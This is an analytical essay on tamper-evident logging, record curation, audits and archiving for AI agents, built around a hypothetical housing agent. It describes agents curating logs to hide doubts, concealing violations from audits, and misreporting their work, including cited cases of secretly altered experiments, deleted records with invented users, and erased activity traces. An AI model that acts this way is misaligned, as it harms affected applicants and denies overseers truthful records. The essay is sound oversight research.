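There were no false alarms. The hash chain detected 90 per cent of the edits because it missed those to the last entry, one of the ten positions. An attacker chooses which entry to alter, so this figure isn't the probability of catching an attacker. The simulated edits also left the later hashes unchanged, but the official in 2041 would recompute them, creating a fork that only the anchored configuration detected.

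The Merkle trees detected changes to the last entry because the 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last batch was complete. In a running log, up to 99 recent entries would not yet be in a complete batch.

To test forks, the researchers anchored one branch, recorded a different one separately and compared the second branch's roots with those on the blockchain. All ten forks failed to match, as they should if the hash function works. The detection rates therefore confirm that the software works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how it would fare against an inventive attacker.

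The overhead is small. A plain log takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, and the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, for a total of roughly 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The slowest 1 per cent of events take about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder is preparing an anchor. These delays would hardly matter for an agent that waits for a database to reply.

The only real agent data consisted of 38 events from five runs of a coding agent. The researchers used them to check the overhead, which was about 14 microseconds more than for a plain log. These runs contained no approvals or delegations, and nobody tampered with them.

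The cost of anchoring is partly a projection. On a test network, each anchor used an average of 91,800 units of gas, the measure Ethereum and similar blockchains use to charge for computation. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 takes 1,000 anchors. At an assumed $2,500 per ether, those anchors would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, where gas is assumed to cost 0.01 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit. They would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at an assumed 30 gwei per unit.

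Larger batches require fewer anchors, but they give an attacker more time to rewrite entries before the next anchor. At one event per second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. A housing agency that decides 40 applications per working day, with ten entries each, would fill a batch about every two hours. The agency would do better to anchor at fixed times, so that entries aren't left exposed overnight after a quiet day.

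The structured fields also made relevant entries easier to find. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. However, the researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, and a plain log is a weak baseline, so a mature audit system might do nearly as well as the structured fields.

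The experiment shows that anchoring catches forks that an unanchored log misses. It didn't compare the prototype with timestamping authorities or signed hashes without a blockchain, so it doesn't show that a blockchain catches more than a cheaper anchor would.

*Agent Flight Recorder* states six limits, including Schneier and Kelsey's. The blockchain may be temporarily unavailable for anchoring, or the operator may deliberately delay it, which goes unnoticed unless someone is watching. If the stored contents disappear, the anchor proves that a log existed but can't restore it. The recorder also doesn't capture what happens inside the model or the messages agents exchange through other channels.

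The most serious limit is that the log may be incomplete, and the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Like any gateway, the recorder misses actions that bypass it, and nobody can tell from the log alone that an event is missing within a batch. The researchers suggest special hardware that would let outsiders confirm that an unmodified recorder was running, but they leave this to future work.

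## Records shaped by the system under audit

A log with no missing events can still mislead, because the agent writes part of each entry or supplies the material for it. Curation means selecting, framing or summarizing what enters a record. It happens before the entry is hashed, so hash chains, Merkle trees and anchors protect the entry equally well whether or not it was curated.

### Three versions of one refusal

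Suppose that on 14 March 2035 the housing agent looked up the applicant's arrears and also opened a reference from her last landlord, who wrote that she had always paid on time. The agent found that the date of birth in the database's reply differed from the one on her form, and it wrote in its reasoning text that the debts might be somebody else's. It then refused her instead of referring the case to an official, because its instructions counted every open case against the agent.

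The agent could curate the entry in any of these ways:

| Curation | What happened | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | The agent opened the landlord's reference and the database's reply | The database's reply |
| Framing | It refused at once because an open case would count against it | "Decided without delay so that the applicant could look elsewhere" |
| Summarizing | It noticed the wrong date of birth and doubted that the debts were hers | "Screening check complete: arrears of 1,900 found" |

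The entry that omits the reference and the entry that omits the doubt contain no false sentences. Even the flattering motive might be partly true, since a quick refusal helps people who need to look elsewhere. All three versions would pass every check, from the entry's own hash up to the anchored root.

The anchor may even give the entry more authority than it deserves. Nobody at the agency had a motive to falsify the case in March 2035, but the agent did when it wrote the entry.

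Curation can also happen without any motive. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox and told it to do nothing until she approved. It deleted or archived more than 200 emails. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* attributes this to compaction, in which an agent compresses older parts of its working text to make room for new material. Her instruction was in the part that the agent compressed. This diagnosis comes from an employee of a company that sells business AI platforms. When Yue asked, the agent said it remembered the instruction, which is some evidence against the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, a log that stored only the compressed text would not show that she had set a limit. The housing agent's doubt about the date of birth could disappear from its record in the same way.

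### When silence gives the sender away

Economists have long studied what a reader should infer when someone with an interest in the outcome withholds evidence. Two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, reach a reassuring answer under the assumption that the sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

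Suppose each housing agency has an inspection score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and may publish it or stay silent. Readers know that every agency has a score. If they assumed a silent agency had the average score of 50, every agency above 50 would gain by publishing. Only those below 50 would then stay silent, so readers would lower their guess to 25. Every agency above 25 would now publish, and the guess would fall again. This continues until only an agency with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing, and readers treat silence as a score of zero.

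Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that the argument fails if readers don't know whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose a quarter of the agencies have never been inspected and can't prove it. A silent agency might be hiding a bad score or have no score at all.

The process then stops at a cut-off of 33. Of all agencies, 25 per cent have no score, and their average quality is 50. Another 25 per cent (a third of the remaining three quarters) withhold scores below 33, which average about 17. Readers who can't tell the two groups apart will estimate a silent agency's quality at 33, the average of 50 and 17. An agency that scored 20 therefore looks better by staying silent, and half of the silent agencies are withholding a low score.

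More generally, if u is the probability that the sender has no evidence, the cut-off is 100 × √u / (1 + √u), which falls slowly as u falls. Even if only 1 per cent of agencies had no score, agencies scoring below 9 could still withhold their scores and pass as having none.

The allocation rules required a screening check, so the reviewer in 2050 would immediately be suspicious of an entry without one, as in Grossman and Milgrom's analysis. No rule required a landlord's reference, and most applicants may not have sent one, so the reviewer can infer almost nothing from its absence, as in Dye's.

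This suggests making it easier for readers to know what evidence should exist. The agency could give every applicant a numbered receipt for each document she submits and require the agent's entry to account for every number, including those of documents the agent opened and considered irrelevant. If document 4 is the reference and the entry lists only documents 1 to 3, readers can see that the reference is missing. Neither theory helps with the flattering motive, because both assume that whatever the sender discloses is true.

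### Whether reasoning text shows what drove the answer

The full reasoning text would include the lost doubt if the agent had written it down. Several experiments have tested how faithfully such text reflects an agent's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. If the housing agent were like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an improper factor led to 100 refusals, a reviewer who read all of its reasoning would find that factor mentioned in about 25 of them. Both models date from early 2025, so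 the percentages are weak evidence about an agent of 2035, but the method would work on any model that someone can still run.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports a larger count that looks much more encouraging. Agents recommended vendors under a regulation that called for certified ones, and in 96.0 per cent of the 6,743 trials where an agent broke the rule, its stated reasoning mentioned the regulation. Some of these agents openly presented their choice as an override. Others named the rule and then broke it without addressing the conflict, which leaves an overseer no rationale to examine. In the remaining 4.0 per cent, or about 270 trials, the agent argued only from cost, quality or delivery, so a reader could not have told from the reasoning that a rule was involved.

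The silent share ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 per cent between models and didn't depend on how often a model broke the rule. Mistral Small had the second-best compliance but the highest silent share. An agency that chooses a model for its compliance may therefore get one whose rare violations are harder to find. When pressure from an employee led an agent to commit a violation despite an instruction meant to guard against such pressure, the agent mentioned that instruction in only 3.3 per cent of cases.

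The gap between 25 and 96 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the two experiments measured different things. Chen and colleagues knew what had caused the answer and checked whether the text mentioned it. The vendor experiment checked only whether the agent mentioned a prominent rule, which it can do without explaining why it broke the rule. The housing agent, for example, might cite the arrears rule every time and never mention the target for open cases. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often a record shows why an agent acted as it did.

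Many customers never receive a model's full reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning and showed a model-written summary instead. In 2025 Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense Claude's longer reasoning. If an agency archives such a summary, another system has further selected what the record includes, and possibly nobody has measured that system's errors. The agency could ask the developer to keep the raw text in case a court needs it later, and to send the text's hash with the summary.

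### Agents' reports on their own work

The outcome field and closing report of a task are shorter than the reasoning, and busy officials are more likely to read them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested AI models on programming tasks that required them to pass tests by following a specification. Every model that cheated still aimed to pass the tests but dropped the specification. The researchers rated cheating and concealment separately, since an agent can do one without the other, and found that the agent's own report was a weak safeguard. They could check the reports because they had recorded all actions outside the agents' working environment, where the agents couldn't reach the record.

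In a case study by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI training experiment, let it appear successful and disclosed the change only after direct questions. Several other models also made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. This is only one case, but it suggests a simple precaution. After every decision, the housing agency could ask its agent whether it had used anything it hadn't listed and whether it had any doubts, and store the answers. A reviewer can't ask the 2035 agent these questions once it is no longer available, and even a false "no" would be a definite statement that the reviewer could test against other evidence.

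Agents also misreport whether people can undo a mistake. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a Fortune report about an investor who built software with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and invented 4,000 users to cover the damage. It told the investor that nobody could recover the data, which was false. If he had archived that answer without investigating further, a later reader would have found a plausible but false record of a permanent loss.

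Huang also observes that a log could show 47 approvals from a user without showing where the approved steps were leading. An official might approve every database query the housing agent makes but never approve a refusal, and the record would still look like evidence of close supervision.

According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had erased records of their activity, but it couldn't establish whether the agents meant to hide what they had done.

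### Police cameras and police reports

Police forces faced the same problem when they gave officers cameras to wear. In ten randomised trials, Ariel and colleagues assigned officers to work some shifts with cameras and others without. On camera shifts, the protocol required officers to record their encounters and tell people they were being filmed, so officers had no choice about when to film. Averaged over the trials, the cameras made no difference to how often officers used force.

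Ariel and colleagues then separated the sites by how closely officers had followed the protocol, in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras are driven by officer discretion* (2016). Force was 37 per cent less frequent on camera shifts than on other shifts where officers followed the protocol, but 71 per cent more frequent where they chose when to film. Switching on a camera during an argument may make the argument worse. The researchers assigned shifts at random, but not whether officers followed the protocol, so forces with more disciplined officers may have differed in other ways too. The trials therefore support taking control of recording away from the party being recorded, but they do not prove that this control alone caused the difference.

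The footage could be intact under either policy. The equivalent for the housing agency is a recorder that captures every database call by default, with no setting that lets the agent choose which calls to record.

The other parallel is the AI-drafted police report. Axon, a maker of police cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that the program didn't keep the first draft. If the final report contains a false statement, nobody can establish whether the AI or the officer wrote it, and the officer can blame the software in court.

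California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to include a disclosure of that fact. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also maintain an audit trail that identifies the officer who used the AI and any footage used for the report.

The housing agency could adopt the same rule for any letter or case note that an official edits after the agent drafts it. A first draft shows who introduced a statement, but a court needs the footage to determine whether the statement is true, because the AI had already chosen what to include in the draft.

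### More audits, deeper concealment

*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model of an obvious response to curated records, which is to inspect more of them. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden released the model in October 2026 as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In the model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can take an authorised path, or break the rules and spend effort on hiding it. More inspection makes breaking the rules less attractive, so some agents stop, but those that continue have a stronger reason to hide what they did.

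A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both effects arise. An agent loses 100 points if an audit exposes a violation. An audit always exposes the violation if the agent spends nothing on concealment. The chance of exposure falls to a half if the agent spends one point, a third if it spends two, a quarter if it spends three, and so on.

| Share of actions audited | Cheapest concealment effort | Chance that an audit exposes the violation | Total expected cost of violating |
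|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 point | 1/2 | 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 × 100 = 3 points |
| 16% | 3 points | 1/4 | 3 + 0.16 × 1/4 × 100 = 7 points |

With four times as many audits, violations that gain the agent between 3 and 7 points are no longer worthwhile. The agent still commits violations worth more than 7 points, but it now puts three times as much effort into hiding them, so each audit is half as likely to expose one. Quadrupling the audits therefore only doubles the overall chance of exposure, from 2 to 4 per cent.

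If an agency expands its audit programme and its auditors then find fewer problems per audit, the agent may be breaking fewer rules, hiding violations better, or both. The agency could easily misread the results. Nordqvist makes the same point about a falling detection rate among the remaining violators.

Gans and Holden also identify conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in the model. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it. The agent must not know in advance which actions the provider will audit, because it could then behave well only on those. The provider must be able to build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

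Even a large penalty may not deter violations if the agent can erase the evidence. Suppose an audit always has at least a one-in-ten chance of exposing a violation, whatever the agent does, and the agency audits 1 per cent of actions. The agent then faces at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, so a penalty above 9,000 points deters a violation worth 9 points. If the agent can instead erase all the evidence at a loss of 5 points, it avoids the penalty and still gains 4 points from the violation, however large the penalty is.

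The results are theoretical, and nobody knows how closely real agents resemble the ones in the theory. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gives some reason to doubt the resemblance. In that study, a threat of review deterred only one registered model, whereas cheating disappeared in every model when one sentence stated the norm. An agent that carefully weighed penalties against gains should have responded more to the threat. A housing agency would be wise to include such a sentence alongside other safeguards.

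Rewards for completing a task can push an agent to cheat. Gans and Holden consider an agent that earns credit only for completing a task, which it can't do by authorised means. If the worst punishment for cheating is losing the credit, the agent has nothing to lose by trying. Suppose completion earns 10 points and cheating goes unnoticed 60 per cent of the time. Cheating then earns 6 points on average, so the agent does better to stop only if an honest "I can't complete this" earns more than 6. In the housing case, a credit for referring doubtful matches to an official would offset the instruction that counts open cases against the agent.

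The reviewer in 2050 will be too late to penalise an agent, so any deterrence has to come from audits in the 2030s. The archive will contain any concealment those audits provoked. The agency should therefore keep its audit schedules, the audit results and the agent's reward rules with the decisions. Without them, the reviewer can't judge whether a clean record came from good behaviour or from an agent under strong pressure to look clean.

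### Reconciliation with outside records

The main remedy is to compare the agency's log with records that neither the agent nor the agency controls, and to explain every difference. Accountants do the same when they reconcile a company's books with its bank statements.

Suppose the screening company holds 10,000 receipts for queries from the housing agency in 2035, but the agency's log contains 9,940 entries for such queries. The reviewer, or preferably an auditor in January 2036, proceeds as follows.

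1. Match receipts to entries one by one. A difference of 60 between the totals could also come from 100 receipts without an entry and 40 entries without a receipt. Here all 9,940 entries find a receipt, which leaves 60 receipts.
2. Look for innocent explanations. The network dropped 35 replies and the software repeated the query, but logged it only once. Officials made 12 queries by hand from the same account. The company's clock put nine queries from New Year's Eve 2034 into 2035.
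3. Investigate the remaining four. Each receipt contains a name and a time, so the auditor can look for a decision about that person shortly afterwards and ask why it doesn't mention the query.
4. Seal the result, including anything still unexplained, and send its hash to an outside witness.

The four unexplained receipts may be the result of another software fault. But without the outside records, nobody would have known there was anything to explain. In terms of Dye's model, the receipts show that evidence exists, so people can infer something from the agency's silence about it.

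Matching records is hard when each organisation uses its own case numbers. Fortune (2026) describes a task reference that travels with each request and appears in the records of every company involved. It is unique to one job and contains no name or account number. The reference doesn't show that anyone authorised the job, so the agent's provider has to link it to the user's approved rule in a signed record. The reference also creates a privacy problem, since even a random number lets people connect somebody's activities across several services.

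An outside count of entries is a weaker check. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes Brian Kuan's small open-source package for hash-chained agent logs. An outside witness stores the number of entries along with the latest hash. If the witness recorded 9,940 entries and the agency later presents 9,938, two have disappeared. The witness solves only part of the problem of missing records, though Help Net Security presents it as the answer. It counts only the entries the agency wrote, so a log of 9,940 entries would pass even though the company answered 10,000 queries.

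Software has to do most of the matching. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days, Kuan told Help Net Security, and investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Reading all 17,600 actions at one per minute would take a person about twelve days without sleep.

People still have to investigate what the software can't match, and too many false alarms can overwhelm them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect violations by firms. In the model, partial investment can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and when human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as detection intensity. In the housing example, 56 of the 60 mismatches were innocent. An agency could review those in a few days, but 5,600 would probably go unread. Fixing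 the logging of repeated queries would remove more than half of the innocent mismatches the following year.

Reconciliation also has to happen early, while the screening company still has its receipts. If the matched list is archived with signed copies of the receipts, the reviewer can repeat the comparison in 2050.

Two records can agree and both be wrong. The agency's and the screening company's records for case 0412 match, but both contain the wrong date of birth. Only a record from the applicant, such as her form, reveals the error.

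Many actions have no counterparty. If the landlord's reference is on the agency's server, no outsider has a receipt showing that the agent opened it. The applicant's submission receipt proves only that the agency had the document. Outsiders also receive nothing when an agent drafts a referral and discards it, or finds something questionable and decides not to pursue it.

Motives leave no independent record either, although patterns across many cases can make a stated motive implausible. Suppose the agent refers 8 per cent of its cases to an official in the morning, but only 2 per cent in the last hour before the agency counts open cases. Unless difficult applications tend to arrive in the morning, "decided without delay so that the applicant could look elsewhere" is a poor explanation for the late-afternoon refusals. The reviewer can establish the pattern from the times and outcomes alone,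 and the officials who received the referrals have their own record of both.

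## How much is produced and what to keep

Reconciliation works only if someone has kept the logs, the receipts and the text behind them, and whether keeping them all is realistic depends largely on their volume. AI models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one. A token of English takes up about 4 bytes, so a trillion tokens a day come to 4 terabytes, or about 1,500 terabytes a year before compression.

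Top companies process roughly a trillion tokens a day, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in *I/O 2026* (2026). Google's total across all its products in May 2026 was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. As text, that is nearly 13 petabytes a month, or about 150 a year. Traffic from outside developers' programs, which would include a housing agency's agent, ran at about 19 billion tokens a minute in May and nearly 32 billion by October, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). At the October rate, that traffic would fill about 67 petabytes a year as text.

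An archive would need much less space than this, partly because agents process the same text repeatedly. At each step, an agent's program sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the model may process the same page fifty times. The Decoder, an AI news site, objected that an earlier Google total mostly reflected computing effort.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents for their daily work. Of 54.9 billion input tokens, 95.7 per cent were earlier conversation that the provider still held in temporary storage. Most of the remaining 2.34 billion were also repeated, but had to be processed again because the temporary copy had expired. The new input was probably 0.5 to 0.6 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the total, and the agents wrote another 0.19 billion. All the new text from eight months of work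 would take up about 3 gigabytes, compared with 220 for the text as processed. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports similar repetition for other agents, at 84.6 to 99.5 per cent of the input. Ordinary chats are shorter and repeat less, so nobody outside Google can tell how far its 150 petabytes would shrink.

### Internal states

A model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's activations in 2026 when they reconsidered what it had believed. In the housing case, activations might help a reviewer find out whether the agent's doubt about the date of birth influenced the refusal.

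Suppose a model has 100 layers and a width of 16,384, so each list contains 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes a number, one token yields 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 3.3 megabytes, which is about 800,000 times the size of the token's text. A trillion tokens in a day would yield about 3,300 petabytes, roughly twenty times the text that all of Google's products process in a year.

Researchers have stored activations on a smaller scale. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) recorded activations at three places in every layer of two small Google models, using 4 bytes a number, to train tools that look for meaningful patterns inside the models. Eight billion tokens, about 32 gigabytes of text, produced about 19 petabytes of activations, or 600,000 times the text. Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes for *Gemma Scope 2*, a later version covering models of up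 to 27 billion parameters. The same space would hold 75 years of text at a trillion tokens a day.

The attention cache is a smaller internal state that a model keeps while it writes to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts it at 70 kilobytes a token for DeepSeek-V3, 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama-3.1 405B. That is still at least 17,000 times the size of the text. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes keeping these caches as the long-term memory of personal assistants. It estimates that a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day would need 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes a year, against 49 megabytes for the raw text. Even in this design, the text is the authoritative record, and the system can discard the cache and rebuild it by reading the text again.

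A reviewer who has a model's weights, input and settings can recompute its internal states, apart from small differences in how machines round numbers. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This favours storage for a research project that uses the same data every week, but not for an archive kept for fifteen years, or about 5,500 days, especially as the reviewer will probably open only a few cases. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a similar project that regenerated its activations throughout, because storing them for a single layer would have taken 4,096 times the space of the text.

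The archive does better to put its effort into securing the model's weights, which it needs only once for each version, than into storing activations. If the weights don't survive until 2050, or the developer refuses to release them, stored activations would be the only trace of what happened inside the model, but they would be hard to interpret without it.

### What the housing agency can keep whole

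*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports an average of 11.4 model calls per session, with about 11,000 input tokens each, in a benchmark where agents handle airline customers. If a housing application is similar, the model processes about 125,000 input tokens for each one. The conversation might be 20,000 tokens long by the end. The table is also based on assumptions of 10,000 cases a year and ten log entries per case, each 512 bytes, the size measured in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

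| Layer | One case | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the log entries | 320 bytes | 3.2 MB |
| Log entries | 5 KB | 51 MB |
| Full text, each part stored once | 80 KB | 0.8 GB |
| Full text, as the model processed it | 0.5 MB | 5 GB |
| Attention cache | 1.4–10 GB | 14–103 TB |
| Activations, one list per layer | 66 GB | 655 TB |

The agency can keep the first three layers whole. Fifteen years of full text would take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Scanned payslips need more space, but at 2 megabytes a case they would add only 20 gigabytes a year. It would be sensible to keep activations only for cases already under investigation.

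The volume of text is therefore a poor reason for an agency to delete its records, especially the reasoning text. In the sessions from OpenAI's coding agent, reasoning made up 36.8 million tokens out of more than 26 billion, or about 0.14 per cent. However, Zhu and colleagues found that both coding agents save a log of every session by default but encrypt the reasoning in it, so an agency that archived those logs would need the developer to decrypt that part.

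Large providers have a harder problem, and so do operators whose agents process video or sensor data. They have to reduce the volume somehow.

### Reducing the volume

Compression is the safest way to save space because every byte can be recovered. Ordinary programs typically shrink English text to between a quarter and a third of its size, which would reduce the storage needed for a trillion tokens a day to roughly 0.4 or 0.5 petabytes a year.

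Storing repeated documents once loses nothing either. The archive files each document under its hash and puts only the hash into the log entry. When the same document comes up again, the software computes the same hash, finds the existing copy and doesn't store another. The allocation rules of 1 February 2035 would take up space once instead of 10,000 times. *Irminsul* (2026) estimates that 12 to 24 per cent of otherwise unique content recurs across separate agent sessions, though only 4.6 per cent in a collection of code-editing runs. These figures come from mixtures of unrelated tasks, so an agency that decides the same kind of case all day should save more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day of traffic from three deployed agents and also found many tool requests repeated across sessions. The archive must still record every request separately, since the same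 request may bring a different answer a week later.

If the single copy of the rules is damaged, 10,000 decisions can no longer be checked against them, so shared documents need more backups than others. Storing a single copy also conflicts with giving each entry its own encryption key, because copies of a document encrypted with different keys look unrelated. The agency could avoid this conflict by encrypting each applicant's papers separately and storing the common rules unencrypted.

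The recorder has to save each new piece of text as it arrives. Storing only the last version of each conversation would take less space, but that version can be missing earlier text if the agent compacted it, as OpenClaw may have done with Summer Yue's instruction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7 per cent of sessions, and an average of 3.7 in those sessions.

Keeping only flagged events saves far more storage but also loses far more information. An operator might keep errors, overrides and appeals in full and delete everything else after a month. That would include the record of the 14 March refusal, because every component worked, no official intervened and the applicant didn't appeal. People choose flags for problems they already worry about. When the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, nobody had seen a reason to flag runs for signs of internet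 access.

Flagging can also prevent comparisons. If the agency keeps the records of all its refusals but deletes those of its acceptances, a reviewer who suspects discrimination can't check whether applicants with the same income and arrears got flats.

As a compromise between keeping and deleting everything, a provider could delete the more detailed records sooner. It could keep attention caches for a week, activations for a month and text for decades, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a problem. This approach helps only with problems that surface quickly. The fourth break-in at Anthropic took about seven months to come to light, and the housing applicant might take six years to complain.

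### What a random sample preserves

An operator that can't keep everything can keep a random sample. Let p be the chance that it keeps any one event, and suppose it decides about each event independently. It discards a given event with probability 1 − p, and it discards all k events in a pattern with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a random 1 per cent of events is kept, the chance of keeping at least one event from a pattern of five is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9 per cent. For a pattern of 300 events, it is 95 per cent.

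| Events in the pattern | At least one survives (1% sample) | At least two survive (1% sample) | At least one survives (10% sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% | almost 100% |

The third column matters because a single surviving trace rarely reveals a pattern. One refusal with a swapped date of birth looks like an isolated slip, and a reviewer needs at least two to suspect the software. To have a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one of five events, the operator would have to keep 45 per cent of all traces. A 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs behind the break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026.

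Samples are better suited to common problems, but they have to be large enough. One per cent of the housing agency's cases is 100 a year, including about 20 refusals. The yearly totals would still show the refusal rate rising by 3 points over fifteen years, but a reviewer could learn little about the cause by comparing 20 refusals from the first year with 23 from the last. A provider with a billion cases a year would keep ten million at the same percentage, enough for almost any statistical question, but it would still have discarded the records of 99 per cent of the people who might later complain.

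The operator should sample whole cases rather than single entries. The error in case 0412 is visible only to someone who has both the application form and the database query. If the agency sampled entries independently at 1 per cent, it would keep both in one case in 10,000.

Who draws the sample also matters, because an agent that influences the selection could keep its best work, and an agency could do the same on its behalf. One safeguard is to anchor the day's log first, then select the cases to keep using a random number that an outside body publishes the next morning. The agency can't know the number when it seals the log, and the reviewer can repeat the draw in 2050 to check that the right cases were kept.

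### Appraisal

Archivists have dealt with excess records for much longer than software engineers have. They use the word "appraisal" for deciding which records have enough lasting value to keep. The US National Archives has long said that it keeps 1 to 3 per cent of federal records permanently. Archivists usually assess a whole series, such as all applications for flats, rather than reading each file. They then set a rule for the series, which may be to keep everything, to destroy everything after a number of years or to keep a sample.

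In *Modern Archives* (1956), the American archivist Theodore Schellenberg set out an influential test for deciding which records to keep. Records have a primary value for the office that made them and may have a secondary value for others, either as evidence of how the office worked or for the information they contain about people and events. By this test, an archivist would almost certainly keep the agency's allocation rules, the agent's instructions and the order that delegated decisions to it. But an archivist in 2036 could reasonably conclude that a sample of the thousands of refusals with the same standard letter is enough to show how the agency worked, and the record of case 0412 would then probably not be kept.

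The main objection to appraisal is that it applies today's criteria on behalf of people whose questions nobody can foresee, and a mistake is irreversible. In *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson worried that archivists who chose records for future historians would compromise the archive's impartiality, so he wanted to leave destruction to the office that had created the records. That would be worse for the housing agency, because the office deciding what to destroy would be the one under review.

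Appraisal made more sense when every file took up shelf space that had to be paid for. Storing all of the agency's text could easily cost less than paying a committee to spend one afternoon deciding what to delete. Privacy may be a good reason to delete some of it, but the agency should then give that reason instead of citing lack of space. Internal states and the largest providers' text still have to be appraised, and it is safer to judge them by the possible harm to the people affected than by how interesting a case looks. A routine refusal of housing would then rank above a long and unusual conversation about a holiday. The archive should keep a copy of its appraisal rule and the number of records deleted under it, so that later readers don't mistake those deletions for suspicious gaps.

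### Hashes of discarded entries

An operator that deletes an entry can keep its 32-byte hash, so the rest of the log stays verifiable. In the Merkle tree of eight entries, the agency could delete the contents of entry 6, keep h6 and still reproduce the anchored root. At a trillion tokens a day and 10,000 tokens an entry, an operator would produce 100 million hashes a day. They would take up about 1.2 terabytes a year, less than a thousandth of the space needed for the text.

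If the log was anchored in 2035, the hash proves that the agency had a particular piece of data in that position then. The agency can't later deny that the entry existed or fill the gap with a more favorable one. A reviewer can also count the gaps and compare them with the deletion rule.

The hash is more useful if somebody else has a copy of what the agency discarded. Suppose the applicant kept the file containing her refusal letter, and the screening company kept its reply. The reviewer can hash each file and look for the result in the log. A match shows that the agency had exactly this document. This works only if the agency hashed each document separately. If it hashed the whole entry together, the applicant would need every other part of the entry, including the random seed, to get the same value. Either way, she would need the original file, because a scan of a printed letter has a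 different hash.

If no copy survives, the hash can't restore the entry or show what it contained, or even whether it was a real record rather than random characters. The agency can add a label with the date, the type of document and the reason for deletion, but the reviewer has to take the label on trust. For case 0412, that might leave a line recording that the agent queried a screening database on 14 March 2035, followed by the 64-character hash of a deleted date of birth.

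## How long the law requires records to be kept

If the housing agency is in the European Union and keeps its logs only for the minimum period in the EU's AI Act, it can delete its log of the 14 March refusal on 14 September 2035. By the time the applicant complains in 2041, the log could have been gone for more than five years. The agent's supplier might still have the technical documentation, but that describes the system in general and wouldn't show that the agent had swapped the day and month of her birth.

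### The EU AI Act

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components and systems for sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and public benefits. An agent that allocates housing for a public authority would very probably be high-risk. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the software supplier is the provider and the public authority is the deployer.

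Article 12, which Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) reproduces, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its whole lifetime, but it doesn't set how long anyone must keep the logs. The logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system in use. These purposes don't include handling a complaint years later, which may partly explain why the minimum period for keeping logs is so short.

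Articles 19 and 26 set that minimum. According to the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The AAI Institute's *record keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the same rule for deployers. A court might well find several years appropriate for housing decisions. But the Act doesn't explain how to work out the period, so one agency could choose ten years and another six months, and both could believe they were complying.

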